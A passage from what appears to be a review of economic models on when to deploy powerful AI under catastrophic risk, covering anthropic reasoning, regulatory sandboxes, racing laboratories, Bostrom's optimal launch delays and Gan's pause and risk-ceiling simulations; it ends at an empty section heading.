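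They suppose that a huge volcanic eruption has a 50 percent chance of happening in a given period, and that humanity would survive it only 10 percent of the time. Write P for the first probability and Q for the second. Among the histories that still contain people at the end, the share with an eruption is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ) = 0.05 / 0.55 ≈ 9 percent.

People who treated this share as the chance of an eruption would underestimate that chance by a factor of 5.5. The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history when the event would certainly kill everyone.

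They applied this to particle colliders. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that colliders would not destroy the world, because cosmic rays had struck the Earth and the Moon with far more energy for about 4.5 billion years without doing so. Ćirković and colleagues reply that this record should not reassure us, since we could not have observed anything else. They prefer a 2005 estimate by Max Tegmark and Bostrom, who used the ages of planets and the relatively late formation of the Earth to put the rate of one such disaster, a collapse of the vacuum, below one in a billion a year.

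Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the historical record is a reliable guide. Survivors tend to see fewer disasters than the true rate would suggest, but long survival is itself more likely if the true rate is low, and the two effects cancel out. Our beliefs should depend on the evidence we have, even if we could not easily have had different evidence.

The volcano example shows the cancellation. Suppose two theories are equally likely at first, and the chance of an eruption is 50 percent under the first and 10 percent under the second. Humanity survives the period with probability 0.55 under the first theory and 0.91 under the second, so survival alone favors the second. The survivors then look for traces of an eruption and find none. This is only slight further evidence, because most people who had an eruption in their past would not be alive to look. Together,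 survival and the absence of traces have a probability of 0.5 under the first theory and 0.9 under the second. These are the chances that no eruption happened, and they do not depend on how deadly an eruption would have been. Belief in the first theory should therefore fall from 50 to 36 percent, the same drop as if the event were harmless, like rain.

The main objections came in the comments on a forum post by Rose (2024), also titled *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. One commenter, Will Howard, imagined a player who draws balls from a jar and dies on drawing a red one. After many safe draws, the player must choose between drawing once more and accepting a fixed 10 percent chance of death. Howard argued that the player should ignore the safe draws, since only players who had been lucky would face the choice. Howard then simulated the game, found that ordinary Bayesian updating gave the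 best strategy, and withdrew the objection.

Philosophers also disagree about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, people should reason as if they were a random member of all the observers who actually exist. Under the *self-indication assumption*, they should also favor theories on which more observers exist. Another commenter, Trammell, showed that the choice between these assumptions need not matter. If the yearly chance of extinction is equally likely to be one half or zero, and the world can last at most two years, then someone alive in the second year should put the chance of the dangerous case at one third under either assumption.

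Lukas Finnveden found that the rules can give different answers if life exists on several planets. In a two-planet example, the self-sampling rule gave a belief of 38.5 percent, and the other rule gave 35.7 percent. Both are well below the initial 50 percent, so survival still counts as evidence. Trammell attributed the remaining difference to a separate puzzle about how many observers there will ever be. Giving survival no weight would require an unusual rule about which observers to compare oneself with. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier post, had also found that only such a rule could rescue the argument.

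Thomas seems to be right, so the figures for ten safe years stand. Ćirković and colleagues are still right that a record without disasters does not show that the hazard is zero. But as Trammell points out, it is also true that a town can have some chance of rain even if nobody has seen rain there.

This does not mean that a planner should deploy AI to gain this evidence. Imagine a thousand separate worlds that each deploy an AI with a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and suppose a dangerous AI causes extinction at a hazard rate of 5 percent a year. After ten years without warnings, humanity is extinct in about 39 of the worlds, which most needed the evidence but never received it. People in the other 961 are right to lower their belief that their AI is dangerous to 6.3 percent, but they would have kept using it anyway.

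## Theory: firms that know more and rivals that may move first

Companies develop AI, and no planner decides when society adopts it. These companies usually know more about their systems than any regulator does, and one that waits may lose its market to one that doesn't. Acemoglu and Lensman's taxes and sandbox address firms that ignore part of the damage they may cause, but in their model the firm and the regulator see the same evidence, and no firm gains by being first.

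### A firm that learns in private

In the 2025 version of *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo study a firm that develops a technology in irreversible steps, through research or wider deployment. Each step helps society if the technology is safe and harms it if dangerous. The firm and the regulator start with the same belief p. The firm then sees everything the regulator sees and perhaps much more. The regulator does not know what else the firm might learn, or how quickly.

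The firm also accepts more risk than the regulator would. It may be less averse to risk. Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest in an earlier draft that it may instead bear only part of the harm or keep an outsized share of the gains.

Suppose, as in one of their examples, that each step multiplies everyone's consumption by 2.7 if AI is safe and divides it by 2.7 if AI is dangerous. Society's risk-aversion coefficient is 2 and the firm's is 1.4. Suppose also that both start with p at 50 percent. The third and fourth columns of the table give the highest p at which each would accept a given amount of development if no more evidence were coming.

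| Steps taken | Consumption if safe / if dangerous (today = 1) | Regulator's highest acceptable belief | Firm's highest acceptable belief | Chance that a dangerous AI gets this far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 / 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 2.7 / 0.37 | 12% | 31% | 45% |
| 2 | 7.4 / 0.14 | 1.8% | 17% | 20% |
| 3 | 20 / 0.05 | 0.2% | 8% | 9% |

If the firm learned nothing, it would not take even the first step, and nobody would be harmed. But suppose a dangerous AI occasionally shows the firm a sign of danger, just often enough that seeing none lowers the firm's belief that the AI is dangerous exactly as in the fourth column. After one step without a sign, that belief is 31 percent, barely low enough for the firm to continue. After two, it is 17 percent, and the firm continues again. A regulator with the same beliefs would have wanted to stop at the start. This is the *weak optimism* mentioned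 earlier.

The last column shows the chance that a dangerous AI goes undetected through this process. Each step reduces that chance to 45 percent of its previous value but makes the damage 2.7 times as bad for society. Because 0.45 × 2.7 is more than 1, the expected loss grows without limit as steps are added, so a little learning can be worse than none. If the firm's risk aversion were 1.6 instead of 1.4, the expected loss would level off, but at a level that is as bad for society as a certain loss of two-thirds of its consumption.

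Weak optimism is a worst case. A firm that quickly discovered the truth would stop quickly, and its private knowledge would then benefit everyone. Koh and Sanguanmoo argue that the worst case is still natural when harms are rare and extreme, because each year without a disaster is only slightly reassuring, as in the earlier survival figures. They also see weak optimism in AI scientists who warn about powerful AI but keep building it. This example is less convincing, since fear of a rival would explain the same behavior.

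### A limit that moves with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an *adaptive sandbox*. The firm can develop the technology up to a limit without paying extra tax for each further step, but it may not go past the limit. The regulator sets the limit at the point where it would stop if it were developing the technology itself with only its own evidence, and it moves the limit as that evidence changes.

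In the example, suppose p starts at 10 percent and the regulator expects to learn nothing more. The limit is then 1.1 steps, enough for a safe AI to triple consumption or a dangerous one to cut it to a third. Without the limit, the firm would take at least 2.7 steps. If outside tests unexpectedly lowered the regulator's belief to 5 percent, the limit would rise to about 1.5 steps.

The sandbox guarantees that society does at least as well as it would if the regulator controlled development directly, whatever the firm learns. If the firm develops AI all the way to the limit, the result is the same as under direct control. If the firm stops earlier because it has found something worrying, society gains from the firm's private evidence, since the regulator is more cautious and would also have stopped had it seen that evidence.

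A constant tax on each step does not guarantee this. The regulator can choose a rate that makes the firm stop in the right place given what both believe at the start, but a weakly optimistic firm will later pay the tax and continue. Subsidies inside the sandbox also do harm, because they keep a firm going after it starts to have doubts. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite Allen's review of ten years of sandboxes for financial products, which found that regulators had turned into "cheerleaders" for the firms they admitted.

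The regulator also has no reason to change the rules halfway. A firm that reaches the limit may ask for more room and say its AI is safe, but the regulator cannot tell whether the firm has strong evidence or is only weakly optimistic. Keeping the limit therefore delays even a firm that really has shown its AI to be safe. Koh and Sanguanmoo think this drawback is small when the regulator learns quickly, as with drugs, where companies test on larger and larger groups and the authorities review the results of each phase. They doubt that regulators will learn as much about AI unless they fund their own research.

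### A rival who may deploy first

In the models so far, anyone who waits can still adopt AI later. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, considers two countries or companies racing for a prize that goes mostly to whichever deploys first. Write V for the value of the prize, S for the share of it that goes to the loser, I for the cost of deploying, and D for what each side loses in a catastrophe. The payoffs are

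deploying first: (1 − S)(1 − p)V − pD − I

letting the rival deploy first: S(1 − p)V − pD.

The term pD appears in both, because a catastrophe hits the side that waited just as hard. It therefore drops out of the comparison, and each side prefers to deploy first whenever

(1 − 2S)(1 − p)V > I.

Suppose V is 100, I is 10, D is 1,000, p is 10 percent and the loser gets nothing. Deploying first is worth 90 − 100 − 10 = −20, and letting the rival deploy first is worth −100. Both sides would therefore rush to deploy an AI that each expects to make it worse off. If D were 10,000, deploying first would still be better by 80 units. Tan thinks nuclear deterrence works differently because a country that does not strike first can expect to survive, so a more terrible war gives it a stronger reason to hold back.

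Competition on these terms removes most of the value of information. Without a rival, either side would deploy only if p were below about 8 percent, but in the race it deploys at any p below 90 percent. A study that raised p from 10 to 50 percent would therefore change neither side's decision and would have no quasi-option value for either.

Warnings fail for the same reason. If a smaller disaster persuades both sides that D is larger than they had thought, D still drops out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the current version of Tan's paper, adds that a greater risk widens the gap between when racers deploy and when society would want them to. A warning can even speed up the race. If one side puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent with its own AI and 15 percent with its rival's, being first is worth an extra 0.05 × D, or 50 units, because it keeps the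 riskier AI from being deployed. That side would deploy even if the prize were worthless, and the larger it thinks D is, the more eager it is to go first.

This assumes that if one side waits, the other will deploy. If neither deploys, both get zero, which is better than −20. A side would also wait if it were sure its rival would.

### Stopping when the danger is known

The heads of AI companies describe their position in similar terms. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed but said such a deal would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask what it would take for two firms to stop.

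They assume that both firms know the hazard exactly. It comes from developing more capable systems, and it ends when both firms stop, though they keep earning profits from what they have already built. Waiting therefore teaches nothing, and the only question is whether the firms stop in time. A firm wants to stop once

proportional gain in its profits from further development ≤ hazard.

If another year of progress would raise all its future profits by 20 percent, the firm keeps developing until the hazard reaches 20 percent a year. The discount rate does not matter, because the gain and the possible loss apply to the same future profits. At the 5 percent yearly hazard used in the previous section, a firm would keep developing as long as a year's progress added more than 5 percent to its future profits, whatever its rival did.

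If each firm can see at once that the other has stopped, both stop no later than the point where this condition holds for two evenly matched firms, because each knows the other will follow. That point can still come very late. With one set of values from Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two such firms may run a risk of catastrophe as high as 78 percent before stopping, compared with 44 percent for a firm whose rival never got started. Much of the danger in this example would therefore remain without a race, because the firms consider only their own profits.

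Slow monitoring makes things worse. A firm that stops first falls behind while its rival, unaware, continues, and the hazard continues too. If news of a stop travels too slowly, both firms may race until disaster strikes. In one example, where the hazard is constant, they can be sure to avoid this only if news arrives at a rate above

ra / (λ − a + d),

where r is the discount rate, a is how fast a firm's own progress raises its profits, and d is how fast its rival's progress lowers them. With r at 0.1, a at 0.5, d at 0.25 and λ at 1 a year, the news may take up to 15 years on average. This is surprisingly lenient. A hazard of 1 a year means a 63 percent chance of disaster within twelve months, so the firms have almost nothing to lose by stopping. If λ is 0.6, the longest acceptable delay falls to 7 years, and if λ is below a, neither firm wants to stop at all. So it is the moderate dangers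 that are hardest to stop a race over.

Distrust does more damage than slow news. Suppose each firm suspects that its rival is unreasonable and would never stop, and news of a stop takes two years on average to arrive. With λ at 1, the firms always race to disaster if each puts the chance that its rival is reasonable below 9 percent. Between 9 and 17 percent, they may stop together or race. Above 17 percent, they will probably stop. At 50 percent, for instance, the chance that two reasonable firms race forever is at most 4 percent. But with λ at 0.6, they always race if each puts the chance that its rival is reasonable below 38 percent.

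Better monitoring can backfire when trust is low. If each firm thinks there is an 8 percent chance that the other is reasonable, both might agree to stop on the same day, as long as news that the other has stopped takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive. If the news arrives sooner, each firm is tempted to keep going until it sees the other stop, and the agreement collapses. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the news takes less than about seven months.

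The hazard in most of the earlier models comes from AI in use, so it would continue after development stopped. Fudenberg and Koh consider this case briefly. The firm then compares its gain from further progress with λ′/(r + λ), where λ′ is how fast the hazard is rising, so a constant hazard does not restrain the race at all, however high it is. Suppose that r is 10 percent and the hazard is rising by one percentage point a year. A firm facing a 5 percent hazard stops when further progress adds less than 6.7 percent to its profits. With a 20 percent hazard, it continues until progress adds less than 3.3 percent, because it expects less future profit that stopping could protect.

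*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can pause and later resume while safety research advances at a steady speed. The hazard depends on how far capabilities have run ahead of safety. When it is low, the firms race. When it is high, they advance capabilities only as fast as safety research progresses, even without government intervention. In between, they may do either. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain. The firms already know how dangerous AI is, so the value of pausing comes from safety progress rather than from learning about the risk.

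### How much safety a month must buy

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how strong a reason a racing laboratory would need to slow down. In the model, three laboratories race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan takes both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. A month's delay gives safety research more time, which lowers the hazard for the rest of the race.

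Under a common rule, chosen to maximize the laboratories' combined value, they would accept another month of delay if it lowered the cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points, which is just the monthly discount rate. A laboratory in a race requires

Nr + k(N − 1)w,

where N is the number of laboratories, k is how strongly a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and w is the prize's share of what the whole industry would be worth. With N at 3, r at 0.25 percent, k at 7.5 percent and w at one half, the sum is about 8.3 points, or 33 times the requirement under the common rule.

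The first term is Nr rather than r because a laboratory that slows down alone bears the full loss from its delay but removes only its own third of the industry's hazard. The second term, which accounts for 7.5 of the 8.3 points, reflects the prize the laboratory might lose. Under the common rule, the period would last 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 percent instead of 75 percent.

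The model assumes that racing laboratories put half of their computing power into making AI more capable. Gan calculated how much a lead must matter for that to be their best choice, but did not measure how strong the competition is. The result also depends on the assumed danger. If full speed carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, a racing laboratory requires a cut of 1.7 points, 6.9 times what the common rule requires. Below about 12 percent, no strength of competition would make the assumed speed the best choice, so the calculation does not apply to the many earlier examples that assume a 10 percent chance. Within the range it covers, a laboratory would turn down many delays that would benefit all three.

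### What would make waiting worthwhile again

Liability would make the first to deploy pay for harm that now falls on everyone. In Tan's winner-take-all model, this private liability must be at least D to prevent deployment at a loss, however large the prize. (The formula printed in Tan's 2025 draft would require no liability in this case, but it does not follow from the draft's payoffs.) Judging by Gan's figures, partial success would still be valuable. If each laboratory fully accounted for the hazard its own research adds for the industry, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 33 percent, even with the contest for the prize unchanged.

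After extinction, however, nobody would be left to sue. Tan suggests catastrophe bonds and escrow accounts, but a deposit that the owner loses only if everyone dies would not deter anyone, so each side would have to pay beforehand, with no refund. In the numerical example, any such charge above 80 would make each side prefer to let the other go first, so neither would go. Someone would need the authority to charge both sides, which is plausible for two American companies but much less so for the United States and China.

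Sharing the prize weakens the incentive to be first. Tan points to the "windfall clause", a proposed commitment to distribute the profits of very powerful AI. In the example, the loser would have to receive at least 44 percent of the prize before the race stopped. Smaller shares help more in Gan's model, where laboratories choose how fast to go instead of only whether to deploy. Cutting the prize from half of the industry's value to a quarter would lengthen the period from 18 to about 29 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 49 percent. But both calculations assume that the winner shares the prize as promised. If the winner gains dominance, as Tan expects, it is hard to see who could enforce the commitment.

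A laboratory can also slow down on its own and hope that others follow. In Gan's model, this achieves only 27 percent of what the same restraint would achieve as a rule for all three laboratories, because the rivals slow down only a little. Safety audits are also much less effective without a limit on speed. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls and outside audits but does not restrict how fast anyone develops AI. Gan finds that if such measures raised safety research from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, the laboratories would race faster in response, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 54 percent. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4 percent.

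A shared rule needs verification, because a laboratory that secretly broke it would still gain a lead. According to Tan, reliable monitoring also helps without a rule, as long as it shows that the rival is years away from deploying. Near the end of a race, monitoring can do harm, because a side that sees its rival about to win may rush out an unsafe system rather than lose everything. Verification therefore works best when the parties have also reduced what the winner gains.

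Inspectors' access matters as much as how quickly they report. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest systems until release, because a firm can then build a large lead before its rival can respond. Inspectors would miss that lead if they saw only released products, so they would need access to systems still in development.

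## Simulations: how long a delay pays

Acemoglu and Lensman's planner takes 40 to 60 years to adopt a technology fully, and in their example nobody dies because of the delay. Bostrom and Gan separately calculate delays for much more powerful AI, with larger potential benefits and harms, and most of their delays last months or a few years. In both of these studies, waiting is worthwhile mainly because researchers make AI safer in the meantime. The planner can learn how dangerous the AI is in only one version of Bostrom's model, and Gan's regulator has to commit to a rule before learning anything.

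### Counting the people who die during the wait

As before, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 after a successful launch. These lifespans correspond to yearly death rates of 2.5 percent (d₀) and 0.07 percent (d₁). Bostrom assumes that a launch kills everyone at once with probability P, the *launch risk*, and that safety research lowers P at a steady rate σ. The planner knows P from the start, so P differs from the belief p, which falls through learning.

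The planner wants to maximize the expected remaining years of people now alive. Waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as

σP > d₀(1 − P) − d₁.

The left side is the launch risk that a year of research removes. On the right, d₀(1 − P) is the share of people who die during the year and would have survived a launch. The others get another year of ordinary life, and d₁ is that year as a fraction of 1,400.

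Suppose research lowers the launch risk by 10 percent of its current value each year. If P is 50 percent, a year of research removes about 5 percentage points and the delay loses 1.2, so the planner should wait. If P is 5 percent, research removes half a point and the delay loses 2.3, so the planner should launch. The two sides balance when P is 18.6 percent. With a discount rate r, they balance at

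P* = (d₀ − d₁) / (d₀ + r + σ),

and a planner who starts at a higher risk P₀ should wait ln(P₀/P*)/σ years.

Damon Binder published an earlier, simpler version of this condition in 2021. Binder's planner cares only about whether humanity survives, so d₀ becomes the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, such as biological weapons, and d₁ disappears. The planner should launch when the yearly percentage increase in the chance of a successful launch is no greater than that background risk.

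The table gives Bostrom's best delays for several starting risks, without discounting. The second column is P*.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch once risk is below | Start at 5% | Start at 20% | Start at 50% | Start at 80% | Start at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | Now | Now | Now | Now | Now |
| 1% | 69% | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
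| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table prints 14.3 years in the last column for a 1 percent yearly fall, but his formula gives 31.4.)

Long delays are best when the starting risk is very high and safety progress is slow but not negligible. If progress is fast, researchers finish most of the work in a year or two. If there is no progress, the planner should launch immediately even at a 95 percent risk, because waiting only means that more people die first. At that risk, a 5 percent chance of living 1,400 years is worth 70 expected years, compared with 40 years without AI.

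If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay is between about 4 and 12.5 years across all the discount rates, gains in quality of life and degrees of risk aversion that Bostrom tries. The assumed lifespan matters more. If a successful launch raised life expectancy to only 60 years, the same formula would give a delay of about 19.5 years, and the planner would launch only once the risk was below 6.4 percent.

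### Reaching capability and deploying it

Bostrom separates the time until superintelligence is technically ready from any pause between that point and the launch, because researchers can't test a system that doesn't exist yet. Once it exists, engineers can probe it directly, raise its abilities slowly and use it to speed up their safety work. He assumes that the launch risk falls at a rate of 5 or 10 percent a year before the system exists. He assumes that these advantages then make it fall at a rate of 70 percent a year for 0.3 years, 25 percent for the next year, 5 or 10 percent for the following five years, and 2 percent after that.

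The next table gives the best length for a pause after the system is ready. The results are based on slower rates of 10 percent, a 3 percent discount rate, moderate risk aversion and a life twice as good after a successful launch.

| Time until the system is ready | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready now | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 4.1 years | 6.3 years |
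| 5 years | 1.5 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 3.0 years |
| 20 years | None | None | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |

Three of these durations keep recurring: 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years. They mark the ends of the first burst of progress and the two stages that follow it. The planner stops waiting when progress slows, so the length of the pause mostly reflects Bostrom's guess about how long each stage lasts, which nobody has measured.

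If the planner can also speed up development, it is often best to do so and then pause before launch, advice Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the system would normally be ready in five years and the risk today is 20 percent. The planner should build the system at once, if possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. The first 3.6 months of work with the real system remove 30 percent of the launch risk, while research done before the system exists would take more than three years to remove as much.

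### A planner who does not know the launch risk

So far the planner has known the launch risk and waited only for safety progress. Bostrom then makes the starting risk uncertain. It could be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, and the planner considers all seven equally likely, for an average of 50 percent. Safety work still lowers the true risk on the same schedule. Each time it removes another fifth of the risk, researchers run a test, which the AI fails with a probability equal to its current launch risk.

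If the system is ready now, the first test comes after about 2.2 months. By then safety work has lowered the average risk from 50 to 40 percent. By Bayes' rule, learning the test result then lowers it to 24 percent if the system passes or raises it to 64 percent if it fails. A single test of this kind can separate terrible systems from tolerable ones, but it provides little evidence about whether the risk is 10 or 20 percent.

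When a planner can run tests, the length of the wait depends on the results. If the system is ready now and later progress is 5 percent a year, a planner without tests should launch after 3.9 years. With tests, the average wait is 1.4 years if the starting risk was really 1 percent, 4.9 years if it was 50 percent and 8.9 years if it was 99 percent.

Learning can lengthen or shorten the delay. In this case it raises the average wait by 1.15 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. But if later progress is 10 percent a year, tests shorten the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the risk slightly, from 15.4 to 16.9 percent, because the planner no longer holds back systems that keep passing.

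The tests raise expected welfare by 0.06 to 3.6 percent across Bostrom's eight scenarios. This gain is the value of information in the sense used earlier. It is small partly because he assumes the tests are rare and fairly weak. He also leaves out one of their main uses, showing engineers what to fix.

### Objections to counting only people now alive

Ordinary medicine might lengthen lives without superintelligence. In the simple model, if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, doubling remaining life expectancy to 80 years extends the best delay from 9.4 to about 15 years. Bostrom tests an extreme case in which the death rate falls, as soon as the system is ready, to the level expected after a successful launch. If the system is ready now, the starting risk is 50 percent and later progress is 5 percent a year, the best pause rises from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to 14.9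 years with a discount rate of 1.5 percent. He adds that a medical breakthrough would matter even before it arrived, because people who expected to live longer could accept a longer wait. But he thinks AI just short of superintelligence is more likely to raise death rates than to lower them quickly, because new drugs need long trials and new weapons may not.

The omission of future generations is more serious. Bostrom lets P stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill, so in his model a 20 percent chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of one person in five. Anyone who finds the risk of extinction much worse is probably thinking of the people who would never be born.

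Suppose the risk of extinction from other causes is 0.1 percent a year and the launch risk falls by 10 percent a year. Under Binder's condition, a planner who cares only about humanity's survival should launch once the launch risk is below 0.9 percent. Starting from 50 percent, that takes about 38 years instead of 9. At today's death rate, more than 2 billion people would die in those 38 years, and some of them would have lived for centuries after an earlier launch.

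One reader objected that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on a slim chance of immortality. The arithmetic supports this, since by this reasoning people with 20 years left who were offered the same 1,400 years should have accepted a 98.6 percent risk of extinction. Today's population would then almost certainly not exist. Bostrom wrote to a different reader, who found the focus on existing people unpersuasive, that he would not argue that this moral view is correct or that it is the one he would endorse overall, but that it may be part of a better view and is worth studying separately. That is a good defense of doing the calculation, but also a reason not to take "launch now" in the first table as advice.

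In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström also objects to the narrow focus on existing people, and accuses Bostrom of using disclaimers to avoid responsibility for a reckless recommendation. Häggström adds that the model counts well-being but leaves out most of what people want. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

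Bostrom answered similar points from readers. Concern for one's children favors a later launch and concern for one's parents favors an earlier one, and he expects the two to roughly cancel out. He also noted that although a surgical patient makes the final decision, someone can still usefully work out the risks beforehand. However, he left the wish that the world should not end for a separate analysis, and including it could easily change the answer. The demand for consent differs from these objections because it concerns who may choose the date, so changing the numbers would not address it.

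### What a regulator can promise

The AI Futures Project uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a jurisdiction reach a given level of capability. As Gan summarizes its proposals, a government could order a temporary pause, reserve minimum shares of computing power (for example, 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research), or make AI companies do their research with models nine months old. It could also cap the existential risk each company may cause, for example at 1 percent a month.

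Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both such a cap, or *ceiling*, and a *deadline*, so that no stage of development arrives more than a year late. A rival country would need roughly a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Both promises depend on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows.

The model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. A laboratory divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models and safety research. In months, the hazard is

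λ = (state hazard + step hazard × pace) × e^(−S),

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Knowledge of 0.69 halves the hazard, and another 0.69 halves it again. Going more slowly adds to the state hazard, which builds up month by month, but not to the total step hazard. In Binder's model, by contrast, the state risk comes from outside threats, such as biological weapons or other, malicious AI systems, and a successful launch would remove it.

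Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, so catastrophe would come after about 11 days on average. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent a month each. The hazard therefore has to fall by a factor of 57, or about 5.8 halvings.

In Gan's scenario, safety research gets 5 percent of computing power, and each month of it removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Giving it all the computing power would multiply its share by 20 but its output by only 2.74, because returns diminish. Halving the hazard once would then take 2.9 months, and all the halvings would take 17.2 months. Development at full speed lasts 18 months, so a year's grace gives the laboratory 30 months. If safety research were less than 17.2/30, or 57 percent, as productive as assumed, the laboratory could not keep both promises under any plan.

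The ceiling alone does not keep the total risk low. A hazard that stayed at the ceiling of 0.0492 a month for 30 months would give a 77 percent probability of catastrophe, slightly more than the 75 percent at full speed. Any plan that does much better keeps the hazard well below the ceiling most of the time.

### Learn, then replay

Gan proposes a plan that nearly reaches this limit. For the first year, the laboratory stops making its models stronger and puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows its original development schedule exactly, one year late.

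The plan works because the laboratory's computing power doubles every six months, so it quadruples in a year. Research that once took half of the computing power then takes only an eighth, and the laboratory can use the other seven-eighths for safety until development is complete.

This plan keeps both promises as long as safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At 69 percent, the first year produces 1.96 units of knowledge and the next 18 months another 2.78, for a total of 4.74, which is just enough to bring the last stage down to the ceiling. This total is more than the 4.05 units needed for 5.8 halvings because the step hazard doubles the danger while the laboratory is still advancing. Between 57 and 69 percent, Gan could neither find a plan that works nor rule one out.

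The chance of catastrophe is 2 percent if research is as productive as assumed and 8 percent if it is only 69 percent as productive, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the main scenario. Customers receive nothing for 30 months. They lose all of the first two years' services but only 13 percent of the value of five years' services, because computing power and model quality grow so much by the end.

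Better evidence about safety research would reduce the loss from keeping the promise. A regulator who could rule out research productivity below the assumed level could choose a plan with 7.5 months of learning, after which 39 percent of computing power would serve customers. The five-year loss would then be 4.1 percent instead of 13, although the chance of catastrophe would be 8 percent instead of 2. The regulator needs to learn how quickly research reduces the hazard here, because a more precise estimate of the hazard would not settle how long the work takes.

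The ceiling can do harm if safety research is much less productive than expected. At a quarter of the assumed productivity, Gan's simulated laboratory falls 52 months behind schedule as it tries to comply. If the full-speed risk is still 75 percent, its chance of catastrophe is also 20 percentage points higher, because a low hazard over many months can add up to more than a high one over a few.

### When an early pause beats a late one

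A month's pause is worth

mA − w,

where m is the knowledge gained in the month, A is the total hazard still ahead and w is the hazard of keeping the current model in use. At the start of the 18 months, A is 1.39 and w only 0.002, so even a month with the usual amount of safety research removes about 0.12 of hazard. Later the current model becomes more dangerous and less hazard lies ahead. After month 15.9, such a pause does more harm than good.

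A later pause could be more useful because stronger models may make safety research more productive, and because what researchers learn from weak models may not apply to strong ones. The table compares 12-month pauses in which the laboratory moves its capability research into safety. Without a pause, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk, starting at once | Fall in risk, starting at the best time |
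|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

The late pause is clearly better only when both things are true, and then by just 3 points. A ceiling can still change the choice. With a looser ceiling of 0.15 a month and the assumptions of the last row, only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 stay within it. Researchers would not learn enough from an earlier pause to protect the final models, and a later one would start after the laboratory had exceeded the ceiling.

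Even if safety research achieves nothing, a pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the laboratory then passes through the most dangerous stages faster. A pause at month 15 raises the chance by 7.7 points, and permanently limiting research to a small share of computing power, without a pause, raises it by 5.4 points. These results assume that each advance is no more dangerous when progress is fast. Bostrom worries about this kind of rapid catching up after a pause, and if he is right, the benefit of an early pause could disappear.

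### Judgments instead of measurements

Gan takes the main inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgments: 18 months at full speed, a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and a 40 percent chance if outside assessors enforce a risk limit. Gan treats enforcement of the limit as a 12-month pause at the start, then calculates how productive safety research would have to be to lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. The resulting figure of 8.3 percent a month is therefore derived from a guess about an outcome and has not been measured directly.

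Some results also hold for other inputs. Gan reran the scenario with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent, lowering the ceiling in proportion, and the limits of 57 and 69 percent did not change. They depend on the proportion by which the hazard must fall, not on its starting level. If development takes 36 months instead of 18, the limits drop to 50 and 59 percent. An immediate pause is still best if all early knowledge carries over.

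Other results are sensitive to the assumptions. If development takes 36 months, the five-year loss to customers rises from 13 to 43 percent. If only half of early knowledge applies to the final models, learn-then-replay cannot keep both promises unless research is at least 7 percent more productive than assumed. The same loss of knowledge moves the best start of a pause from the beginning to month 2 if development takes 18 months, and to month 21 if it takes 36. The most important thing to measure is therefore probably how well safety research on today's models will work on much stronger ones.

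### Waiting before and after a capable system exists

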